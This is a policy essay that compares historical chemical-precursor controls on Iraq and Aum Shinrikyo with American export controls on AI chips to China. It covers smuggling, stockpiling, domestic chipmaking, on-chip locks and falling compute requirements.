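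Evidence about older accelerators comes mostly from small purchases. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese contracts and tenders from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s for remote control of a container terminal.

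Four A100s would need more than 1,600 years to do the arithmetic of GPT-4's training run at the 30 percent rate assumed above. But a port's control system may need only a handful of chips, and the university was willing to use gaming cards alongside data center chips in the same project.

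## How well does the comparison between chemicals and chips hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for the ways buyers get round controls. Chinese chip buyers have used middlemen, substitutes and early purchases, much as Iraq did. It holds less well for the goods. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling these chips than they had of controlling thiodiglycol. But once a model exists, a small group can copy it and run it on a couple of dozen gaming cards.

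### Who has compared them

Several writers have cited chemical controls as a precedent for compute governance (regulating AI through the computing power it needs). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) likens AI chips to both fissile material and chemical precursors. It points to the Australia Group as a model and credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. Iraq's record only modestly supports that claim, since licensing probably slowed Iraq but did not stop its gas attacks.

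Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) rely more heavily on the chemical case in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide. They call the Chemical Weapons Convention's focus on precursors a "strong analogy" because, they argue, regulating an input may be more practical than regulating the output. Under their proposal, states would declare their data centers, register chips and accept challenge inspections. They concede that the treaty has worked poorly against powerful or uncooperative states.

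In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the chemical treaty's inspectorate with four other security arrangements. One of these, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors, and a secret Soviet program went undetected until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues concluded that an agreement on AI would probably need effective verification.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this literature and repeats the "strong analogy" without testing it. It examines the nuclear comparison more closely and finds that it fails at the border, where detectors can pick up radioactive material but not chips. In this respect chips are more like thiodiglycol than uranium, since radiation detectors can't pick up thiodiglycol either.

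These papers mostly draw on the treaty and the control lists. They don't include the narrower parallels with Iraq's brokers and stockpiling or with Aum's laboratory, which rest only on the two histories and on what is known about the chip trade.

### Substitutes and middlemen

Consumer GPUs resemble commercial chemicals in that the few buyers of concern are hard to spot among many legitimate ones. But a weapons program buys the same thiodiglycol as an ink maker, whereas a gaming card is inferior to a data-center accelerator even after modification. Chinese workshops can give the card more memory and a slimmer board, but its links to other cards stay slow.

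The European rules on explosives precursors are a closer match, because they restrict some substances only above a set concentration. American chip rules similarly leave most slower chips unrestricted. In both fields, a buyer may try to make up for a weaker product by getting more of it. With chips, this becomes less effective as the number grows, at least in training, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

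Chip resale follows the Iraqi pattern more closely. Iraq ordered in its own name until licensing began in 1984, then turned to fronts and brokers. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie report that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the United States rewrote its definition of controlled chips in October 2023. They take this as a sign that the new definition covered the right products. That seems fair, but buyers can still evade a well-defined control, as Iraq did with false end-user certificates.

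The routes are also similar. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, says third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly served as grey markets for China. It compares this trade to the spyware trade, where brokers and resellers have reportedly helped sales grow despite export controls.

Officials are more likely to find a diverted chip than a diverted chemical, because the chip has to stay in a computer to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers and buyers of high-end chips report every resale or move, and that tamper-evident cameras in data centers show whether the chips are still there. A chip could also measure how long signals take to reach it from known places, which would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country.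 In April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remained in authorised locations.

Remote access has no counterpart in the chemical cases. Iraq had to bring the chemicals into the country, but a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and a location check would find every chip where the exporter said it would be. The American rule of November 2026 therefore covers who uses a data center as well as where it is.

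### Buying before the rules change

Iraq tried to stock up before supplies tightened, and Chinese companies had similar reasons to buy early. CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s, the slowed-down versions of the A100 and H100, that China acquired before the United States banned them in October 2023. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the buyers. The count doesn't show how many of these chips the buyers would have bought even if they hadn't expected a ban.

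H800 chips, which were legal until October 2023, were still good enough to train an impressive model released more than a year later. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train R1, whose release in January 2025 caused a sharp fall in American technology shares.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. One reason is that newer chips soon surpass them. If the speed of new data center chips keeps doubling every 1.4 years, a chip bought today will have about 37 percent of the speed of a new one in two years, and about 8 percent in five. Iraq's thiodiglycol did not become outdated in this way. A buyer who stocks up on chips early can therefore get through a year or two of restrictions, but after that needs new supplies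 to keep up with competitors.

### Making chips at home

China makes a much larger share of its AI chips than Iraq made of its precursors. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, including 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. (It also gives the total as 4.8 million, but its components add up to 4.6 million.) Domestic chips would be about two-fifths of the stock, whereas Iraq made about 5 percent of its precursors. The projection leaves out smuggled chips and assumes that Nvidia would deliver 1.9 million of its China-specific chips in 2024 and 2025.

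According to the Financial Times report, factories in China will make roughly 2.5 million of the 3.5 million Chinese AI chips expected in 2026. The parallel with in-house synthesis is weaker for the rest, which are made abroad, because their supply still depends on other governments.

The quality of Chinese chips is harder to establish. In 2022, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, surprised experts by making 7-nanometre chips, which they thought its equipment could not produce. SMIC used older machines and built up each complicated pattern from several simpler exposures. Export restrictions keep it from buying the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines made by the Dutch company ASML. CSIS reported that Huawei was allegedly testing an EUV prototype and wanted to produce 5-nanometre chips by 2026.

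Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is "generations behind" in important areas and another that recent Chinese chips approach recent Western designs. Both could be true, because a good design can partly make up for an older factory. The average Chinese chip may also be much weaker than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' January estimate implies that China's output of 3.5 million chips is equivalent to about 400,000 H200s, so the average chip would be equivalent to about a ninth of an H200. That fraction is probably too low, but China can clearly do less with these chips than their number suggests.

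The parallel with Aum is weaker still. Aum could make sarin with trained chemists and a rural compound, but it could not have made an advanced chip. Large states can make their own chips, but doing so is very visible. Ansari reports that researchers consider monitoring new chip factories one of the more practical forms of verification.

Controls on earlier stages of production also work differently for chips. Controls on chemicals usually affect more industries and more innocent buyers the further they reach back from the finished weapon. Advanced chip production depends on fewer companies at its earlier stages, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government that wants to hinder chipmaking can therefore control those machines without licensing thousands of ordinary businesses.

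One objection is that strict controls give the target a reason to build its own industry. Ansari describes a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. Iraq's case fits the model, since it kept importing nearly all its precursors as long as brokers could deliver them. But Iraq also lacked the time and equipment to build much, so its case cannot show that it kept importing because the controls were leaky.

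### A leak that lasts for years

A chemical weapons program uses up its precursors, so it has to keep buying them as long as it keeps producing, whereas a chip works for years. If smugglers delivered 50,000 chips a year and each lasted five years, the buyer would have 250,000 in service at the end of the fifth year. If officials then stopped the trade completely, the last of those chips would work for another five years. A chemical program that lost its supplier could keep producing only until its stored precursors ran out.

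A failed chip control is therefore harder to remedy. But a chip that lasts can be found and inspected, and perhaps switched off. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that chips, unlike inert raw substances, are designed. A manufacturer could build one that stops working unless it regularly receives a new digital licence, or that connects only to chips on an approved list. They think firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could provide such functions without a new physical design.

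Ansari is less optimistic. The H100's security features protect customers who share a machine in the cloud, but they do not stop an owner from attacking the chip physically. Some better methods exist only as designs. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the chips in use. That would be too late for the chips China already has.

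Gaming cards are an even harder case. Aarne and Petrie think that recalling cards consumers already own is impractical and that most of the protections they propose would suit consumer cards poorly anyway.

### Few makers

When one government refused a licence, Iraq could try another. The UN investigation of the 1980s found that Iraq's precursors, equipment and materials had come from several Western states, according to a paper by SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute.

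Ansari notes that in 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced processors, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A licensing office could monitor sales of those AI chips without examining the rest of the industry, which offices overseeing common industrial chemicals could not do.

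Concentration also makes the control depend on a few governments' decisions. In 1984 Britain acting alone could not keep eight chemicals from Iraq, because other countries sold them. In 2026 the United States could reopen the supply of H200s to China largely by changing its own policy. Chatham House complains that such reversals leave allies unsure which American policy to follow.

The concentration may not last. Ansari describes scenarios in which the chance to build controls into new chips ends between about 2032 and 2036, as China expands its factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. These dates are rough guesses, but even the later one leaves little room for delay if new chip mechanisms take six to eight years to develop and spread.

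### Large training runs and small copies

Aum killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with what remained of a chemical weapons program it had mostly dismantled. Nobody can train a leading AI model with a similarly small remnant of a chip stockpile. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that such training now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects easy for other governments to see, but that this could change.

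Electricity use can reveal AI training, but only at large scale. Training BLOOM, a language model, in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or 150 kilowatts on average. That is roughly a thousandth of the power the H100s in the Grok 4 example would draw. Ansari found no published figures on how often a search based on power use would mistake other computing for AI training.

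A developer can also divide a medium-sized run so that no single provider sees all of it. RAND, an American research institute, calculated that someone could in theory hide BLOOM's training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. The chemical treaty's declarations have the same weakness because they don't cover anyone who stays below the yearly limit.

Scale offers much less protection once a model exists. A trained model is a file of parameters that people can copy like any other file. The 21 RTX 5090s needed to hold DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $151,000 at October 2026 prices, not counting the computers around them. Adapting a model to a new purpose usually takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training, according to research Ansari cites.

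Unlike a computer file, a chemical weapon cannot be copied. If Iraq had sent an ally a ton of mustard gas, it would have had one ton less for itself.

### Less computing for the same ability

Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by about 400 percent a year, which taken literally means fivefold. Because chips also get cheaper, he expects the cost of any given ability to fall by a factor of ten within about a year.

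The effect on controls depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Training GPT-4 would have taken about 23,000 RTX 4090s for 100 days, under assumptions that favor gaming cards. The table shows how that number changes if methods improve and the cards stay the same.

| Years of progress | Cards, if methods improve twofold a year | Cards, if methods improve fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
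| 0 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 11,500 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 5,750 | 920 |
| 3 | 2,875 | 184 |

At the faster rate, a task that now takes a well-funded company will be within reach of a university department in three years, while at the slower rate it will still take thousands of cards. Precursor requirements do not fall in this way, because chemistry sets the minimum amount of precursor needed to make a given amount of agent.

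A regulator could respond by lowering the limit, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. But each reduction would cover more ordinary users. Ansari cites Puri's warning that a limit low enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Chemical regulators face the same trade-off when they lower a declaration limit.

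### Do chips stay governable?

Proponents of compute controls answer that most advances in efficiency also improve the largest models. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect developers with more chips to stay ahead of those with fewer. The leaders could then use their stronger models to defend against harms that weaker ones make possible. On this view, governments need to control only the largest current systems and do not have to keep any particular ability out of reach permanently.

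This argument depends on the leaders continuing to advance. Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to stop frontier development altogether, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a pause. If the leaders stopped while methods kept improving elsewhere, developers with fewer chips would begin to catch up. Falling requirements are therefore a bigger problem for a long halt than for a control meant to preserve a lead. A stronger model also may not always help the defender. Barnett and Scher think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against.

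Proponents also argue that exempting consumer cards would do little to weaken controls. Belfield would leave most small-scale computing out of any controls. Aarne and Petrie argue that a buyer who wanted enough gaming cards for a large cluster would need a noticeable share of world supply, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon find out. If necessary, officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. They could also encourage makers to restrict the software that most consumer chips run, as is done with game consoles.

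The purchases of 2026 partly test Aarne and Petrie's argument. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards for AI, and the press reported it within the year, so buying on that scale was indeed hard to hide. Discovery did not prevent the purchases, though. Aarne and Petrie were describing a future agreement that the major powers had joined, whereas the Chinese companies had not promised to avoid such cards. The argument is still plausible for such an agreement. But the United States is trying to slow China without its consent, and the exemption has clearly weakened that effort.

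Some doubt that chips are the right thing to control. Chatham House argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", because smugglers supply the chips, developers learn to do more with fewer, and success increasingly depends on how widely people use AI. Its main example is DeepSeek, which it says owed its progress to better use of memory and to synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips.

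DeepSeek's success shows how much good engineering can save. But the company trained R1 on H800s, which the first American rule did not control, so the case is also evidence of a gap that the United States closed in October 2023. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Its other example is a Huawei phone that appeared in 2023 despite controls on 5G technology. The phone was a warning about Chinese ingenuity, but it is little evidence of whether a country can make millions of AI accelerators.

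Mueller makes a more radical objection, which Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position. Mueller regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic. This conclusion would follow if scattered ordinary machines could train leading models, but so far decentralised projects have trained models of about ten billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

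The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Chatham House still wants export controls, and would add limits on the computing used in training, restrictions on what people can ask of a model, and checks on customers who reach advanced systems through the cloud. The limits on training are themselves a compute control. Ball doesn't expect any system to achieve absolute control, but he too would start with the frontier, because the few companies there are easy for regulators to identify. On the other side, CSIS says export controls are meant to raise the cost of competing, not to create a perfect embargo.

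### Slowing a state or stopping a small group

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a state and a small group as the same problem. A state that wants to lead in AI needs a very large number of chips, so a control can slow it down even if some chips get through. CSIS projected that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, three times China's total, and the American chips were faster on average.

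CSIS also warned that national totals could mislead, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips. It thought China could already combine smuggled, slowed-down and domestic chips to assemble 100,000 for a single project, about as many as the largest American training runs used at the time. It expected this approach to fail once a single model required millions. Iraq similarly met its smaller needs through one broker, but those needs did not multiply every few years.

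A small group with a finished model could run it on a few cards from an ordinary shop. Aum had more than $1 billion and bought its chemicals inside Japan, and a similar group could buy 21 gaming cards domestically without facing export controls. Getting the chips would be easier than finding a capable model and turning its answers into something that worked, the stage where Aum often failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", which they say would substantially limit what such actors can do. This holds for training large models, but much less for running them. The plan reflects this by also calling for better protection of model parameters and checks on customers who want help with dangerous subjects.

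Locks built into chips would also affect states and small groups differently. Ansari argues that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so an imperfect lock could still restrict a large cluster. A small group would need to unlock only a few chips. It would have less equipment, but Ansari thinks well-funded groups could carry out some attacks with commercially available tools.

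Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious users could run and adapt models on a few consumer cards, but expect those users to have trouble getting the parameters of powerful models. That holds only if developers keep the parameters secret, and companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs. If small amounts of computing proved dangerous, Aarne and Petrie think new restrictions on consumer cards would achieve little, because so many are already in private hands. They think police and intelligence agencies would then have to handle the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree to ban the release of models with the skills of an expert virologist. States would have to agree before such a model is released, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.
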